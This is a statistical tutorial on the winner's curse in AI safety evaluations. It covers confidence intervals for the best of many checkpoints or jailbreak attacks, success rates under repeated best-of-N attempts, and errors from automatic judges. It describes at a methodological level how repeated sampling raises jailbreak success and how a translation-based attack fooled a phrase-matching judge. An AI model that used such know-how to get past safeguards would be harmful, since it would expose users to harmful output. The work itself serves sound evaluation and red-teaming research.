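# Confidence intervals for the best of many evaluated models, checkpoints or attacks

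## Why the best score in a sweep is too high

An evaluation of an AI model consists of a set of test items and a rule for scoring the answers. Safety evaluations usually score more than one thing. A developer may run the same test on fifty checkpoints (snapshots of a model taken during training) and keep the one that responds safely most often. A red team (people who attack a model to find its weaknesses) may try fifty jailbreaks, which are prompts for getting past a model's safeguards, and report the one that worked best. Each model, checkpoint or attack is a *candidate*, the whole set of evaluations is a *sweep*, and the candidate with the best observed score is the *winner*.

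The winner's observed score tends to be too high. If the winner were retested on a very large set of new items, it would on average score lower than it did in the sweep. Statisticians call this the *winner's curse*, a term from the study of auctions, and decision analysts call it the optimizer's curse. It also affects public leaderboards. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimates that it adds between 0.09 and 3.86 percentage points to the top score on 14 benchmarks. The usual error bar doesn't account for choosing the winner by its score, so it contains the right value less often than its stated confidence level.

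### Scores, standard errors and coverage

Suppose a red team tries an attack on 400 harmful requests, and the model gives a harmful answer to 240 of them. The *attack success rate* is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer. Here it is 60%, which is the attack's *observed score*. Another 400 requests of the same kind might have given 57% or 62%. Running the same 400 again might also change the score, because language models usually pick their words partly at random.

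Those 400 requests matter only as a sample. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), a statistical guide from the AI company Anthropic, treats the items of a test as a random draw from a much larger, unseen pool of possible items. The *true score* is the average a candidate would reach over that whole pool. "True" means only this, so a test has a true score even if its items resemble nothing in real use and the score is therefore useless.

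The *standard error* measures how far an observed score typically falls from the true score. For a pass/fail test with n independent items and an observed pass rate p, it is

√(p(1 − p)/n).

With 400 items and a rate near 50%, the standard error is √(0.25/400) = 0.025, or 2.5 percentage points. Halving it takes four times as many items, because the standard error is proportional to 1/√n.

A 95% *confidence interval* runs from 1.96 standard errors below the observed score to 1.96 above it. For the attack that scored 60%, the interval is 60 ± 4.9, or 55.1% to 64.9%. If the evaluation were repeated many times with new items, the true score would stay the same but the interval would change. *Coverage* is the share of repetitions in which the interval contains the true score. An ordinary 95% interval contains it in 95% of repetitions and misses it in 5%. Half of the misses occur because the observed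 score is too high, and half because it is too low.

Even before any selection, that figure depends on the test having enough items and on those items being independent. The 1.96 comes from the normal distribution, the bell curve that averages approach as the number of independent items grows. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against such intervals for tests with fewer than a few hundred items; one of its examples is a tool-use benchmark with 20. A test that contains ten rewordings of each harmful request holds less information than one with the same number of unrelated requests. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found a standard error of 1.34 points after allowing for the grouping, against 0.44 without. The calculations below assume 400 independent items, which keeps both problems small.

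The third condition for the 95% to hold is that the evaluator chose the candidate before seeing any scores, and a sweep breaks this condition.

### How picking the maximum picks luck

*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces a small example from the decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler. Two candidates have the same true score, and each observed score is independently equally likely to be a fixed amount too high or the same amount too low. Each observed score is therefore right on average. But the higher of the two is too high whenever at least one of them is, which happens 75% of the time, and too low only in the remaining 25%. On average, the winner's observed score exceeds its true score by half the fixed amount.

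The general argument is hardly longer. Call the candidate with the largest true score the best candidate; it may or may not win. In every repetition of the sweep, the winner's observed score is at least as high as the best candidate's observed score, since otherwise the best candidate would have won. Now average over repetitions. The best candidate is the same candidate every time, so its observed score averages out to its true score. And no winner can have a true score above the largest one. Therefore

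average observed score of the winner ≥ largest true score ≥ average true score of the winner.

The argument assumes only that each candidate's score, taken alone, is right on average. The scores don't have to be normally distributed or independent, and there can be any number of candidates. The two inequalities describe different errors. The first is the gap between the reported best score and the highest true score of any candidate in the sweep. The second is the loss in true score from sometimes picking the wrong candidate. Both errors affect an evaluator who deploys the winner, because the winner's own true score is then the one that matters.

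### Many equally good candidates

The size of the excess depends on how many candidates there are and how close together their true scores are. In the simplest case, m candidates have identical true scores and independent normal errors with the same standard error. For errors of this kind, it is also the worst case, because differences between the true scores can only lower the excess. When the true scores are identical, the candidate with the largest error wins, so the average excess, in standard errors, is the average of the largest of m independent draws from a standard normal distribution. Ben-Haim's notes list this average for up to ten candidates. For 50 candidates it is 2.25 standard errors, which follows from the values that Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian (2026) tabulate in *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise*.

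The ordinary interval lies entirely above the true score whenever the winner's error exceeds 1.96 standard errors. Each of the m errors stays below that threshold with probability 0.975, so all of them do with probability 0.975^m. The interval lies entirely below the true score only if every error is below −1.96 standard errors, which has probability 0.025^m. Coverage is therefore 0.975^m − 0.025^m, a special case of a formula that Benjamini, Hechtlinger and Stark (2019) quote in *Confidence Intervals for Selected Parameters*. The subtracted term is negligible for all but the smallest sweeps.

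| Equally good candidates | Average excess, in standard errors | Average excess, in points (400 items, rate near 50%) | Coverage of the ordinary 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.4 | 95% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.9 | 88% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.8 | 78% |
| 50 | 2.25 | 5.6 | 28% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 6.3 | 8% |

Going from 50 candidates to 100 adds less than a point to the average excess, because the largest of many normal draws grows very slowly with the number of draws, but it reduces coverage from poor to almost nil. At 50 candidates, the average excess is already larger than the 4.9 points that the interval extends downward, so a slightly larger excess removes most of the remaining coverage.

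When the candidates are equally good, testing them on more items does not improve the interval's coverage. With 50 such candidates and 1,600 items each, the standard error falls to 1.25 points and the winner's average excess over its true score falls to 2.8 points. But the interval shrinks by the same factor, so it still covers the winner's true score only 28% of the time. If the candidates do differ, coverage can improve once the standard error is small compared with those differences.

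Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026), in *Inference conditional on selection*, simulated 2,000 sweeps of 100 equally good candidates and put an ordinary 90% interval around each winner's score. The interval contained the winner's true score in 0.85% of the sweeps. The corresponding formula gives 0.95^100, or about 0.6%, and chance could explain the difference.

Real scores are averages of passes and fails, so they are only approximately normal. Viakhirev and colleagues checked how much this matters by resampling item-by-item results from language models and classifiers. The inflation they measured was typically 0.60 times what a normal model predicts with a budget of 16 items for the sweep, and 0.96 times with 1,024 items. The normal model is therefore usable at a few hundred items and, if anything, slightly overstates the inflation.

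### Why two candidates are a special case

In the table's first row, with two candidates, the winner's score is too high by 1.4 points on average, yet the ordinary interval contains the winner's true score exactly as often as it should.

Selection changes the direction of the misses. With two equal candidates, the interval lies too high if either error exceeds 1.96, which has a probability of 4.94%. It lies too low only if both errors fall below −1.96, which has a probability of 0.06%. The total is 5%, as for a single candidate, but in nearly all the misses the interval is now too high.

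Benjamini and colleagues prove that this holds whatever the two true scores are, as long as the errors are symmetric around zero and exchangeable, meaning that swapping them leaves their joint distribution unchanged. The errors need not be independent. In any outcome where candidate 2 wins, we can swap the two errors and reverse both signs to get an equally probable outcome where candidate 2 still wins by the same margin. Candidate 1's new error is candidate 2's old error with its sign reversed. So the probability that candidate 2 wins and its own error is within 1.96 of zero equals the probability that candidate 2 wins and candidate 1's error is within 1.96 of zero. Adding the probability that candidate 1 wins with an error in that range to both sides shows that the winner's error is in the range with the same probability as candidate 1's error, which is 95%.

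So a two-sided interval doesn't need to be wider for the better of two candidates. But a claim such as "the true safe-response rate is at least 55.1%" uses only the lower end, which is too high 2.5% of the time for a single candidate and almost twice as often for the better of two equal candidates. With three or more equal candidates, the added cases where the interval is too high outnumber the avoided cases where it is too low, so the two-sided interval's coverage starts to fall.

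### Unequal candidates and shared items

When candidates' true scores differ, as they usually do, the truly best candidate wins more often and the winning score is less inflated. If one candidate always wins, its score has no winner's curse. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives figures for three candidates with evenly spaced true scores. The winner's score is too high by an average of 0.85 standard errors when the true scores are equal, 0.54 when they are one standard error apart, 0.21 when they are two apart, and 0.07 when they are three apart. (The original 2006 article gave 0.22 for a spacing of one because of a simulation error, and people still reproduce that table.) If one standard error is 2.5 points, the average excess is about half a point for three candidates whose true scores are 5 points apart, compared with 2.1 points for three equal candidates.

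Coverage also recovers as the winner's true lead grows, but more slowly when there are many rivals. In simulations by Neufeld and colleagues, a 90% interval covered the winner 77.9% of the time when one candidate truly led the 99 others by 3.5 standard errors, and 88.8% when it led by 7. *Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2019) plots coverage against one candidate's true lead in fields of 2, 10 and 50. Coverage stays close to the nominal level with two candidates but falls well below it with 10 or 50 when the lead is small. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) puts the condition in terms of close competitors. This is a better guide than the total number of candidates, but it is harder to use because an evaluator sees only the observed gaps, and the true gaps may be larger or smaller.

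Real sweeps also break the assumption that errors are independent. Evaluators normally give every candidate the same items, and an item that is hard for one model tends to be hard for others. If the 400 items drawn happen to be easy, all the scores rise together. Miller expects positive correlation even between unrelated models.

This correlation reduces the winner's curse, whereas negative correlation would increase it. The reduction can be calculated exactly when every pair of candidates has the same positive correlation ρ. Each candidate's error is then the sum of a part shared by all candidates, with weight √ρ, and an independent part, with weight √(1 − ρ). The shared part moves every score by the same amount and averages to zero, so it does not affect which candidate wins or the average excess. The average excess is therefore √(1 − ρ) times what it would be if the errors were independent.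 For 50 equal candidates, it falls from 5.6 points to 4.0 at ρ = 0.5 and 1.8 at ρ = 0.9.

Correlation also improves coverage. With 50 equally good candidates and ρ = 0.5, the ordinary 95% interval covers the winner's true score about 68% of the time, compared with 28% under independence.

Shared items are also the better design when the number of test runs is limited. Viakhirev and colleagues compared eight configurations of one model on MMLU-Pro questions. Scoring all eight on the same 64 questions inflated the winner's score by 3.1 points, while giving each its own 8 questions inflated it by 18.9. Much of the difference comes from having fewer questions per configuration, which alone makes the standard error 2.8 times larger. Most of the rest comes from the correlation between configurations' scores on shared questions.

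### Two example sweeps

We will compare methods using two invented sweeps. Each has 50 candidates, 400 items per candidate, a standard error of 2.5 points and a winner with an observed score of 60%.

In the SPREAD-OUT sweep, the candidates are attacks and the score is the attack success rate. Four attacks score close to the best one, at 58, 57, 56 and 55%. The other 45 attacks score 10% each.

In the CROWDED sweep, the candidates are checkpoints and the score is the safe-response rate, the share of requests they respond to safely. All 49 rival checkpoints score between 50% and 59%.

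An evaluator who ignores the selection would report the same interval for both winners, 55.1% to 64.9%, though the evidence behind them is very different. In the SPREAD-OUT sweep, 45 of the attacks trail by 50 points, or 20 standard errors. None of them could plausibly have won by luck, so the winner was in effect selected from only five attacks. If those five were exactly equal, the average excess would be 2.9 points and the coverage 88%, as the table shows. A correction that treated all 50 attacks alike would adjust for 45 that had no real chance of winning, and the methods for correcting the interval differ largely in how they avoid this unnecessary adjustment.

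In the CROWDED sweep, however, luck alone could produce the observed range of 50 to 60%. If all fifty checkpoints had a true rate of 55%, we would expect a top score of about 60.6% and a bottom score of about 49.4%. It is quite possible that training made no difference to safety across these checkpoints and that the "best" one has a true rate of 55%, just below the lower end of the printed interval. The direction of the error also matters, because an inflated attack success rate makes a model look more vulnerable to that attack than it is, while an inflated safe-response rate makes the chosen checkpoint look safer than it is.

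Using the same standard error of 2.5 points for every candidate is a simplification. It makes almost no difference for the leading candidates, since the formula gives 2.45 points for a score of 60% and 2.5 for a score of 50%. For an attack at 10%, the formula gives 1.5 points. Using 2.5 therefore overstates how much the scores of the 45 weak attacks in the SPREAD-OUT sweep vary by chance, but even with the larger error they remain far too low to compete for the best score. The calculations for both sweeps assume that the candidates' errors are independent unless a correlation is given.

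## Deciding what the headline number should state

The top score in both example sweeps is 60%, which a reader could take as an estimate of at least four different quantities. A sweep gives good evidence about some of them and almost none about others, so the evaluator has to choose one before computing an interval.

### Four quantities behind one headline

Someone about to deploy the winning checkpoint needs the *winner's true score*. It is an unusual target, because a repetition of the sweep may produce a different winner, and then the interval has to contain a different number. (An interval can be right in 95% of all repetitions or, more strictly, in 95% of those that any given candidate wins.)

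The *largest true score in the sweep* is the best candidate's true score, whether or not that candidate had the highest measured score. For the fifty attacks, it is the true success rate of the most effective one.

The *worst case over all attacks* also includes attacks that nobody tried. Many readers of a red-team report probably want this number, since real attackers aren't limited to the evaluator's list.

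The *procedure's average* is the average score on fresh items that the whole search-and-select procedure would achieve over many repetitions. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, define it for software that tunes prompts automatically. Each repetition draws a new development sample, runs the search with the same budget and scores whatever the search returns on new items. A developer who plans to run the same search on the next model would want this figure.

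A small example shows how these quantities differ. Suppose two checkpoints have true safe-response rates of 55% and 50%, and their observed rates have independent errors with a standard error of 2.5 points each. The largest true rate is always 55%. Selecting the checkpoint with the higher observed rate picks the better one in about 92% of repeated evaluations. The selected checkpoint's true rate is 55% in those evaluations and 50% in the rest, and averages 54.6%. Its observed rate averages 55.1%.

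The winner's true score can't exceed the largest true score in the sweep, which can't exceed the worst case over all attacks. A valid lower limit for the winner's true score therefore also applies to the other two. Upper limits carry over only in the opposite direction, so an upper limit for the largest true score also applies to the winner's. If the list of candidates is fixed, the same limit applies to the procedure's average, which is a weighted average of true scores from that list. A sweep can't give an upper limit on the worst case over all attacks without assumptions about how untried attacks resemble tried ones.

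A lower confidence limit is harder to get for the procedure's average than for the winner, because repeating the procedure might return worse candidates. Zhang and colleagues handle a version of this problem by fixing a shortlist, then repeatedly selecting a candidate from it and scoring that candidate on separate items.

An evaluator may not need to choose between reporting the winner's true score and the largest true score in the sweep. Zrnic and Fithian's zoom correction gives an interval for the winner, with less weight on a candidate the further it trails. They prove that this interval contains both true scores with the stated probability. Their proof requires an error bound that treats all candidates alike.

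### Which way the error runs

Selection biases a score in the direction the evaluator selected for, so a checkpoint chosen for its safe-response rate looks safer than it is. If the winner of the CROWDED sweep has a true rate of 55%, it responds unsafely to 45 requests in 100, while the headline implies 40. This error is dangerous because it favours releasing the model. Similarly, when a developer tests fifty defences and keeps the one with the lowest attack success rate, the reported rate is too low.

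When a red team picks the strongest attack from its test results, that attack looks stronger than it is, which errs on the side of caution. But if readers take the number as the worst case over all attacks, it can also be too low, because an untried attack may be stronger. In the SPREAD-OUT sweep, the winner's curse adds at most about 2.9 points on average if only the five leading attacks matter. An untried attack that worked on 80% of requests would make the 60% headline 20 points too low.

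We have no reason to expect these errors to cancel. Using more test items reduces the winner's curse but doesn't account for untried attacks. Adding attacks to the sweep makes missing a strong one less likely, but it increases the winner's curse if the new attacks perform about as well as the best one. Correcting only for selection lowers a figure that may already understate the worst case. The corrected figure is still the better estimate of how well the selected attack works, and the report should describe it that way.

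### One-sided limits

A two-sided interval suits a measurement that other people will reuse for purposes the evaluator can't foresee, but many safety decisions depend on only one limit. If a developer will release a checkpoint only when its true safe-response rate is at least 50%, only the lower limit matters, and the evaluator can put the whole 5% error allowance on that side. For a single candidate chosen in advance, a one-sided 95% limit lies 1.645 standard errors from the observed score instead of 1.96. With a score of 60%, the lower limit becomes 55.9% instead of 55.1%. The evaluator has to choose which limit to report before seeing the scores.

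Selection affects the upper and lower limits very differently. With 50 equally good candidates and independent errors, the ordinary one-sided lower limit is correct only if none of the 50 errors exceeds 1.645 standard errors. The probability of that is 0.95^50, or about 8%, compared with 28% coverage for the two-sided interval.

If every candidate has the same standard error, the winner's ordinary upper limit needs no correction. The upper limit for the candidate with the highest true score is at or above that score 95% of the time, and the winner's upper limit is never lower, because the winner has the highest measured score. The winner's limit is therefore at or above the highest true score at least 95% of the time, however many candidates there are and however their errors are correlated. If the standard errors differ, the evaluator can compute an ordinary upper limit for every candidate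 and report the highest.

In the SPREAD-OUT sweep, the red team can therefore state with 95% confidence that none of the fifty attacks has a true success rate above 64.1%. The zoom correction, too, protects the lower end more than the upper end.

| What the headline states | Lower limit from the sweep | Upper limit from the sweep |
|---|---|---|
| Winner's true score | Needs a correction for selection | The ordinary limit is enough |
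| Largest true score in the sweep | The winner's corrected limit works | The ordinary limit is enough |
| Worst case over all attacks | The winner's corrected limit works | None without further assumptions |
| Procedure's average | Needs more than the winner's limit | The ordinary limit is enough if the list is fixed |

The table applies when the standard errors are equal and the sweep selects the highest score. If the sweep selects the lowest score, as in a search for the best defence, the two columns swap roles.

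The lower limit is enough to support a claim that a model is vulnerable, and finding stronger attacks later would not undermine that claim. Claiming that a model withstands attack requires an upper limit, which the sweep provides only for the attacks it tested.

### Comparing two defences by their worst attack

Suppose one defence faces 5 attacks and another faces 50, and every attack has a true success rate of 50% against both. With 400 items per attack and independent errors, the top observed rate averages 52.9% for the first defence and 55.6% for the second. The defences are equally good, but the one that faced fewer attacks looks better by 2.7 points. With only 100 items per attack, the standard error doubles to 5 points and the top rate for the second defence averages 61.2%.

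A longer list of attacks is also more likely to contain a very effective one, which raises the largest true score. Correcting for the winner's curse won't remove this increase, because it isn't a statistical bias, but it still makes the comparison unfair to the defence that faced the longer list.

Using the same attacks and the same number of items for both defences helps, but the winner's curse can still inflate the top observed rate more for one than the other. If one attack succeeds 50% of the time against a defence and the other 49 succeed 10% of the time, the top observed rate averages 50%. If all 50 succeed 50% of the time, it averages 55.6%, even though the strongest attack's true success rate is 50% in both cases.

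Comparing two defences attack by attack, on the same requests, avoids taking a separate maximum for each defence and is also more precise. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, shows how much pairing can improve precision on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. For two models that score near 50%, a difference must be about 11 points to be statistically significant if the analysis ignores that both answered the same problems. Pairing the results by problem lowers this threshold to 8 points, and averaging several answers per problem as well lowers it to between 2 and 4. These thresholds apply to one comparison chosen in advance. If the evaluator reports the attack with the largest difference between two defences, the selection problem returns.

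### An attacker's repeated attempts

Attackers also take a maximum, because they can send the same request, or variants of it, many times and stop when the model gives a harmful answer. When an evaluator picks the best attack from a sweep, an attack that won through luck will probably do worse on the next 400 requests, so its score overstates what it can do. But an attacker who succeeds through luck on the hundredth attempt still has the harmful answer. Repeated attempts are therefore part of the threat, and an evaluation should include them in the score and state how many were made.

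If each attempt on a request succeeds independently with probability p, the probability of at least one success in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^K.

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) calculates that if each independent attempt succeeds with probability p = 1%, the probability of at least one success is about 60% with 90 attempts and about 98% with 400.

The formula holds for a single request but fails if p is an average over requests that differ in difficulty. Suppose half the requests have p = 2% and the model never complies with the other half. The average is still 1%, but 90 attempts now succeed on 42% of requests instead of 60%, and 400 attempts succeed on 50% instead of 98%. Further attempts add little once the requests in the first half have succeeded, because the other half never will. For any given average, variation between requests can only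 lower the success rate after several attempts.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, model this variation with a method they call SABER. They treat each request's p as a draw from a Beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. Its mean is α/(α + β), and a small α puts many requests close to zero. Averaging (1 − p)^N over the distribution gives the share of requests on which all N attempts fail. For large N, this share is approximately

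Γ(α + β)/Γ(β) × N^(−α),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole. If p were the same for every request, this share would fall exponentially. Under the Beta model it falls only as a power of N, because the requests that remain are increasingly the hard ones.

With α = 0.4 and β = 4, values that Feng and colleagues use in a simulation, one attempt succeeds on 9% of requests, 100 attempts on about 74% and 1,000 on about 89%. If every request had a 9% chance per attempt, 100 attempts would succeed on more than 99.9%. A larger α makes success grow faster with the number of attempts. (One passage in the paper has this the wrong way round, but the formula is clear.)

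To use the model, an evaluator makes n attempts on each request, counts the successes and finds the α and β that make those counts most probable. The version that usually performed best then starts from the observed success rate after n attempts, A(n), and extrapolates:

A(N) ≈ 1 − (1 − A(n)) × (n/N)^α.

Feng and colleagues tested SABER on 159 harmful requests with three attack methods, two target models and two automatic judges. From 100 attempts per request, it predicted the success rate after 1,000 with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. A simpler method, which uses each request's observed success share as p in 1 − (1 − p)^N, had an average error of 12.04 points. It does badly because it sets p to zero for any request with no successes in 100 attempts, and so predicts that further attempts will never succeed. In one of the twelve combinations, the actual rate was 75.2%, while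 SABER predicted 74.3% and the simpler method predicted 63.4%.

The Beta model is pessimistic by construction. It gives no request a success probability of exactly zero, so the predicted success rate approaches 100% as attempts increase. Some real curves hardly rise over the range tested. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) compares two kinds of attack on the same model and defence. Going from 1 to 100 queries raised the success rate of one by 62.3 points and the other by 3.0 points. Feng and colleagues' confidence interval for their extrapolation is also too narrow for some purposes, because it allows for uncertainty in α but treats A(n) as known. If the 159 requests are meant to represent a larger pool, A(n) has its own standard error of up to 4 points.

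Success rates grow with the number of attempts at different speeds for different attacks, so the winner of a sweep can depend on how many attempts are allowed. Feng and colleagues found that one attack on GPT-4.1-mini was weaker than another with a single attempt but stronger with 15. If a red team runs 50 attacks with 100 attempts per request and reports the best, the winner's curse still applies to the choice among the 50.

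### When attack success rates can be compared

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many published comparisons of attack success rates don't support the conclusions drawn from them. In their account, a success rate estimates a probability that depends on what counts as success, which pool the requests come from, what resources the attacker has and how the evaluator combines several attempts into one result. They consider a comparison meaningful if the underlying probabilities are sensible things to compare, which they call conceptual coherence, and each success rate is a valid measurement of its probability. They liken a failure of coherence to comparing two-year survival under one medical treatment with three-year survival under another.

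Their main example is a published comparison of two attacks on a Llama 2 chat model, with success rates of 89% and 31%. For the 89% rate, a request counted as a success if the best of 392 responses passed the judge, while the 31% rate was based on one response per request. If a request has at least a 1% chance of success per attempt, it will succeed at least once in 392 attempts with a probability of 98% or more, so the gap doesn't show that the first attack is more effective.

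The first attack varied the settings that control how the model samples its words. To see what those settings contributed, Chouldechova and colleagues collected 49 responses to each of 100 requests under each of 49 settings. The success rate for a single response stayed near 20% under almost all settings, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 responses rose as the sampling became more random. More randomness lowered the success probability of many requests but raised that of others from practically zero to slightly above it, and a small probability is often enough to produce at least one success in 49 attempts.

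In another experiment, they sent a Llama 2 model 160 requests from a large comparison of 17 jailbreak methods, without using any jailbreak. They sent each request 50 times with very random sampling, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The best jailbreak in the original comparison had a reported success rate of 88%, and most of the others were below 60%. The judges weren't identical, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but plain repetition is evidently a strong baseline. Nguyen and colleagues saw a similar effect with 50 other requests. According to their strictest automatic judge, none of the requests succeeded with one response each, and 50% succeeded with 100. One author informally checked the latter figure by hand and got about 42%.

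Nguyen and colleagues also report a case in which two attacks swapped rank when the response limits changed. The first attack had a success rate of 64%, against 32% for the second, when it could use up to 25 responses per request and the second could use only one. When both were limited to five, the first fell to 16% and the second rose to 66%. The change also reduced the number of separate searches that the first attack ran, so the response limit may not account for the whole reversal. They recommend reporting success rates at several budgets, alongside the rate for unmodified requests given the same number of attempts.

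When an evaluator chooses among attacks, the label "Top-1" is also ambiguous in the literature. It can mean that at least one attack worked on a given request, or it can mean the success rate of the single best attack over all requests. Chouldechova and colleagues call the latter "Best 1" and give two definitions of it. One is the best attack's probability of success on new requests, which is the largest true score in the sweep. The other is the expected top score on the same requests that the team used to find the attack, so it includes the winner's curse.

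Equal budgets don't guarantee valid measurement, because the judge may make different errors on different systems. If a judge correctly flags a share t of harmful answers and wrongly flags a share f of harmless ones, an attack with a true success rate a has an expected reported rate of

t × a + f × (1 − a).

In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both have a true success rate of 50%, and the judge is 80% accurate on each. But the expected reported rates are 46% and 60%, because the judge misses more successes on one system and raises more false alarms on the other. The requests can also be invalid. Of ten supposedly prohibited political requests, the researchers found only one where compliance would clearly have broken the policy.

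### What the interval treats as random

A confidence interval describes how much a score would vary if the evaluator repeated certain steps, and its meaning depends on which ones. The evaluator can draw new items, generate new answers to the same items, or obtain new verdicts on the same answers.

NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 summary from the US standards agency, distinguishes benchmark accuracy (accuracy on a test's fixed set of questions) from generalized accuracy (accuracy on the larger population of similar questions). Generalized accuracy corresponds to the true score defined earlier. The usual standard error is valid for generalized accuracy but too large for benchmark accuracy, because only the answers vary there. Two models can therefore differ significantly on a benchmark without differing significantly on the kind of question it represents.

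Suppose an attack succeeds 20% of the time on half of 400 requests and every time on the other half, for an average success rate of 60%. With one answer per request, the standard error is 2.4 points if the 400 requests are a sample from a larger pool, and 1.4 points if the result is meant to describe only those 400. With ten answers per request, the standard errors fall to 2.0 and 0.4 points. More answers can nearly eliminate the second error, but the first will always include the variation from the choice of requests. For the same reason, 400 requests with 100 attempts each don't amount to 40,000 independent items. If the score is success within 100 attempts, each request supplies one pass or fail, so n in the standard error formula is still 400.

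Wang warns against judging noise by how much scores vary between checkpoints during training. All the checkpoints answer the same questions, so this variation doesn't measure how the scores would change with different questions. That omission may matter little when two models are compared on the same questions. In Wang's example from a software-engineering benchmark, the choice of questions contributed about a sixth as much to the standard error of the difference as randomness in the answers did. The omission matters more for a claim about one checkpoint's true safe-response rate.

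Automatic judges add variation that the usual interval omits. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) computed standard errors that account for the choice of judge model and the wording of its instructions. In applications to safety and political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones. In chatbot comparison data, coverage of the usual 95% interval got worse as the sample grew, because the interval narrowed while the error from the judge remained.

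Repeated attempts make false positives more likely. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge which wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, independently each time, would report success on about 39.5% of requests after 50 attempts at each, even if no answer was harmful. Choosing the highest-scoring attack can then favor attacks whose answers the judge often misclassifies. In their benchmark, a translation-based attack ranked first of eight, with 96.0% success, under a judge that only looked for refusal phrases, but last, with 2.7%, under a judge that assessed the content of the answer. Many of the answers simply translated the request back into English. Retesting that attack on fresh requests with the same phrase-matching judge would probably reproduce the high score, because the error comes from the judge rather than from chance.

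## Estimating how far the winner's score is inflated

An evaluator can find out how much luck contributed to a winning score by testing the winner again on fresh items. If there is no budget for that, the evaluator can estimate the average inflation from the sweep's results and subtract it from the winning score.

A crude correction is to subtract the 5.6 points of inflation that 50 equally good candidates would produce, but that is too much in the SPREAD-OUT sweep, where only five attacks compete. Viakhirev and colleagues give an upper bound on the average excess that holds whatever the gaps between candidates or the shape of the errors. It uses S, the square root of the sum of all M candidates' squared standard errors. The average excess is at most S√((M − 1)/(2M)) if the errors are independent, or S(M − 1)/M if no two candidates' errors are negatively correlated. For the example sweeps,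 the bound for independent errors is 12.4 points, which is too loose to use as a correction.

### Resampling the items

Xu and colleagues estimate the excess in the winner's score with the m-out-of-N bootstrap. A bootstrap imitates a repeat of the evaluation by drawing at random from the items already used. The evaluator picks a winner on the resampled items and measures how far its score there exceeds its score on the full test, which stands in for its true score. The input is a table with one row for each of the N items and one column for each candidate.

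1. Draw m rows at random, with m smaller than N, putting each row back before the next draw. A row holds every candidate's result on that item, so the resample keeps the correlation between candidates.
2. Score all the candidates on the resample and find the new winner.
3. Take the new winner's score on the resample and subtract its score on all N items.
4. Repeat this thousands of times, average the differences and multiply by √(m/N).

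The multiplication is needed because a score on m items varies √(N/m) times as much as a score on N items, which makes the excess larger by the same factor. By default, m is N^0.9 rounded down, which is 219 for a test of 400 items. The method needs no new model runs.

With normal errors, this procedure would subtract about 2.4 points from the winner's score in the SPREAD-OUT sweep, leaving 57.6%. The 45 weak attacks have no effect because they never have the top score in a resample. In the CROWDED sweep, if the other 49 scores are evenly spaced between 50% and 59%, it would subtract about 4.6 points, leaving 55.4%.

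### Why the resample has to be smaller

The ordinary bootstrap draws N rows, and it underestimates the excess when candidates are nearly tied. If all the candidates are equally good, their observed scores differ only by luck, but the bootstrap treats those scores as the true ones. A candidate that was lucky in the sweep therefore has a head start in every resample and can win with less new luck. The third step counts only the new luck, so its estimate is too low. Drawing fewer rows (a smaller m) increases the new luck, so the head start matters less.

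For equally good candidates with normal errors, the shortfall has a simple formula. Let s be the standard error and e the tabulated average excess, in standard errors. A candidate's total luck in a resample is the sum of an old part with variance s² and a new part with variance s²N/m. The largest total averages e × s × √(1 + N/m), and the new part supplies a share (N/m)/(1 + N/m) of it on average. After the multiplication by √(m/N), the estimate averages

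e × s / √(1 + m/N),

where the correct answer is e × s. The ordinary bootstrap, with m = N, finds 71% of the excess. The default finds 80% on a 400-item test, and m = 20 would find 98%. With 50 equally good checkpoints, these figures amount to 4.0, 4.5 and 5.5 of the 5.6 points.

Simulations by Xu and colleagues are consistent with this. They simulated two models with true scores of 50% and 50.5% on 500 items, and the winner's score was inflated by 1.23 points on average. The default correction left 0.22 points of inflation. In a second run with m = 41, 0.05 points remained.

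A very small resample can overstate the inflation, because its noise can hide real gaps between candidates. When the two true scores were 50% and 60%, the better model nearly always won and the real excess was under 0.01 points. The default still subtracted 0.18 points, and m = 41 subtracted 0.82. In a wider set of simulations, exponents between 0.4 and 0.9 worked about equally well for closely spaced candidates, while larger exponents did better for well-separated ones. The default did badly only when all the candidates were tied. With 100 tied candidates, its typical error was about 50% higher than that of the best exponent. An evaluator who expects near-identical candidates, such as neighbouring checkpoints, could reasonably choose a smaller exponent, but should do so before seeing the scores.

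### What the theorem assumes

The winner's curse among tied candidates shrinks in proportion to 1/√N as the number of test items, N, grows. Xu and colleagues prove that what remains after their correction shrinks faster. Their theorem assumes that the list of candidates is fixed, that scores lie between 0 and 1, and that the items are independent draws from one source. It also assumes that the candidates fall into tiers, with exactly equal true scores within each tier and gaps between tiers that don't shrink as N grows. Candidates' results on the same item can be correlated in any way.

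The theorem also requires m/N to approach zero as N grows. At the default exponent, m/N falls so slowly that it is 55% for 400 items and would reach 10% only at ten billion, so the theorem is weak support for using the method on a real test. Exact ties are also an idealization, and Xu and colleagues warn that the correction can leave some bias or remove too much when true gaps are about as large as the sampling noise. The main evidence for the method is its performance in trials.

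### Evidence from 14 benchmarks

Xu and colleagues applied this correction to the public results of 14 benchmarks and got adjustments of 0.09 to 3.86 points, seven of which exceeded one point. The largest was for the instruction-following part of LiveBench, which has 81 models but only 50 items. The smallest was for WildBench, which has 988 items.

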